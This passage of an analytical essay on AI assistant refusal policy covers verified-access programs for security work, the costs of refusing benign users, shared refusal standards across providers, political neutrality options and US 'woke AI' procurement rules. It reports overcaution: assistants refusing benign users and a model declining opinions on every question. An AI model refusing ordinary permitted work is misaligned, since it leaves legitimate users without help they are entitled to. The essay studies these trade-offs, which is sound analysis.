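Even so, Anthropic was right to switch to visible blocks. A user who sees a block can object, rephrase or go elsewhere, but a researcher who doesn't know about one may rely on a bad answer. Once people know that hidden safeguards exist, they may also suspect them whenever a reply is weak.

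### Verified access

Verified access separates benign users from malicious ones before they ask. If 600 of the 950 benign users refused in the first example passed the checks, along with 2 of the 50 malicious ones, the 600 would get their help back and harm would rise by 2 units. Among the remaining 398, the malicious share would be 12% instead of 5%, so refusing them would be easier to justify. Displacement would outweigh the benefit of refusing them only if x exceeded 4.5, up from 1.7.

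The benefit depends on how many legitimate users apply and how quickly they get an answer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, now taking longer |
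| Specialized | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organizations, up to 25 users | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. For the Defense tier, it aims to answer within two days, down from seven business days earlier in October. That is still too long for a company that has just discovered an intruder in its network, so security teams would have to apply before they need access.

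Individuals must show a government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic says it can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Members must generally also let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, though some organizations are exempt.

These conditions are likely to put off the people who care most about privacy, who are also among the most likely to run a model themselves. The engineer techtipsy balked at them and instead used the open-weight model GLM 5.3, from a European host, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the repair. The scheme was meant to keep defenders on hosted assistants, but it failed to keep this one, at least for that job.

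OpenAI's program, Daybreak, requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI checks a government ID. The program isn't open in every region.

OpenAI has also removed some approved individuals' access after discovering a fault in its own verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would be approved again. Approved users can still get refusals. At the lower of its two levels, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its strongest model, Astra, and relaxes them only on less capable ones.

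Some malicious users will pass the checks, and OpenAI says it doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. But if a verified user misbehaves, the company has their name and a record of their requests, which makes this option much safer than relaxing the filters for everyone.

Verifying users works better for professions than for hobbies. A penetration tester can cite certificates and clients, but a novelist researching a poisoning has no comparable proof, and few people would submit a passport to research one chapter. For users like the novelist, better filters are the only realistic remedy.

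### Common standards across providers

If every hosted assistant refused the same dangerous requests, a person turned away by one could not simply ask another. But refusals vary between assistants. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote extremist persuasion that Claude and GPT models almost always refused. A shared minimum standard for refusing such requests would prevent harm without restricting other users much.

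For borderline requests, a shared rule could backfire. Suppose 10% of refused users leave: 7% go to another safeguarded assistant and 3% to an unsafeguarded model. If all the safeguarded assistants adopt the same rule, the 7% can no longer get an answer by switching among them. If half of them then choose an unsafeguarded model, d rises from 0.03 to 0.065, and the value of x at which displacement outweighs the benefit (at m = 0.05) falls from 1.7 to about 0.8. When hosted assistants have different rules, frustrated users can switch to another one and still be monitored. Uniform rules might also help the leading proprietary companies at the expense of open models, as Kireyev and Vitorino found.

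A common standard should therefore be short and cover only the most dangerous requests. Companies could also share verification, so that a defender approved by Anthropic wouldn't have to start again with OpenAI. However, a shared database of passports would attract thieves.

The US government is relying on voluntary cooperation for now. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An agreement between hosted providers would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

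### Political questions

Political answers need a different comparison, because an unwelcome opinion on school vouchers doesn't cause the kind of harm D describes. A company's main concern here is being useful and fair to people who disagree, and it has three broad options.

An assistant can give both sides of a political issue. In Stray and colleagues' study, conservatives and liberals approved of balanced answers almost equally, so neither group had much reason to leave. This works less well when one side is wrong about the facts, or when people think the other side should not be heard, as many did on abortion.

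A company can also have the model discuss a subject without giving its own opinion, for example by explaining the arguments about the death penalty without taking a side. OpenAI seems to want roughly this, since its published test penalizes both personal opinions and unjustified refusals. Anthropic's test focuses on whether the model helps both sides equally.

Most users lose little when a model declines to give an opinion, but the model has to be consistent. A model that declines to give an opinion on one president and criticizes the next will look more biased than one that criticizes both. Declining also becomes absurd when a model does it on every question, as Gemini's answer about Musk and Hitler showed.

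The third option is to let users choose a viewpoint. Judging by the same study, this wins slightly more approval than balanced answers do. But people who choose a viewpoint hear less from the other side, and an assistant that argues for whatever they already believe can mislead them about how strong their case is. Many people also never open the settings menu, so the company still needs a fair default.

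One sensible way to combine the options is for the assistant to present both sides and withhold its own opinion by default, but write a one-sided essay when a user asks for one. This seems better than a permanent partisan setting because the user knowingly chooses a one-sided answer for a single task. No experiment appears to have compared how long people keep using an assistant under each of the three options.

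### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The US government applies its own definition of neutrality to the language models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means being accurate and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

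That exception allows viewpoints that users choose. The order also lets companies comply by disclosing their models' instructions, specifications or test results. It covers only government purchases and says the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But if an agency cancels a contract because a company hasn't fixed a violation, the company has to pay for removing its model.

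Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to ask each seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about the model's filters, its scores on bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

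Companies objected more strongly when the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, began turning the principles into a contract clause. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a letter from the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The group said the draft would be hard to implement because its standards were vague and no language model can be perfectly accurate. It wanted companies to promise only commercially reasonable efforts.

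The agency revised the draft, but Will (2026) reported in August that companies still disliked the neutrality principles and feared that the clause could exclude open-source AI (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version came out around the start of October. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Later that month the Pentagon issued its own guidance (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

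The main danger is that officials will use a neutrality rule to push for answers they like. The only example of ideological dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarizes research on unconscious bias could satisfy the order's first principle, but a company's lawyers might still worry that it violates the second. Vought's memo drops the example from its statement of the second principle, which makes the wording more even-handed, but agencies still decide what counts as a violation.

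Officials can also accuse a company of bias in disputes that are not about slanted answers. 商傳媒 reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and for a time ordered agencies to stop using them. Trump later said he no longer considered the company a security threat, but other companies will have noticed that a refusal can lead to such an order.

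The order applies only to government purchases, but it could also change what the public gets, because retraining one model for everybody is cheaper than maintaining two. A company could limit this by giving government customers separate instructions. If it changes the public model instead, some users may come to see the assistant as the government's. Similarly, people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment trusted ChatGPT less after reading about its supposed ties to the other party. Publishing the instructions would at least let users check what had changed.
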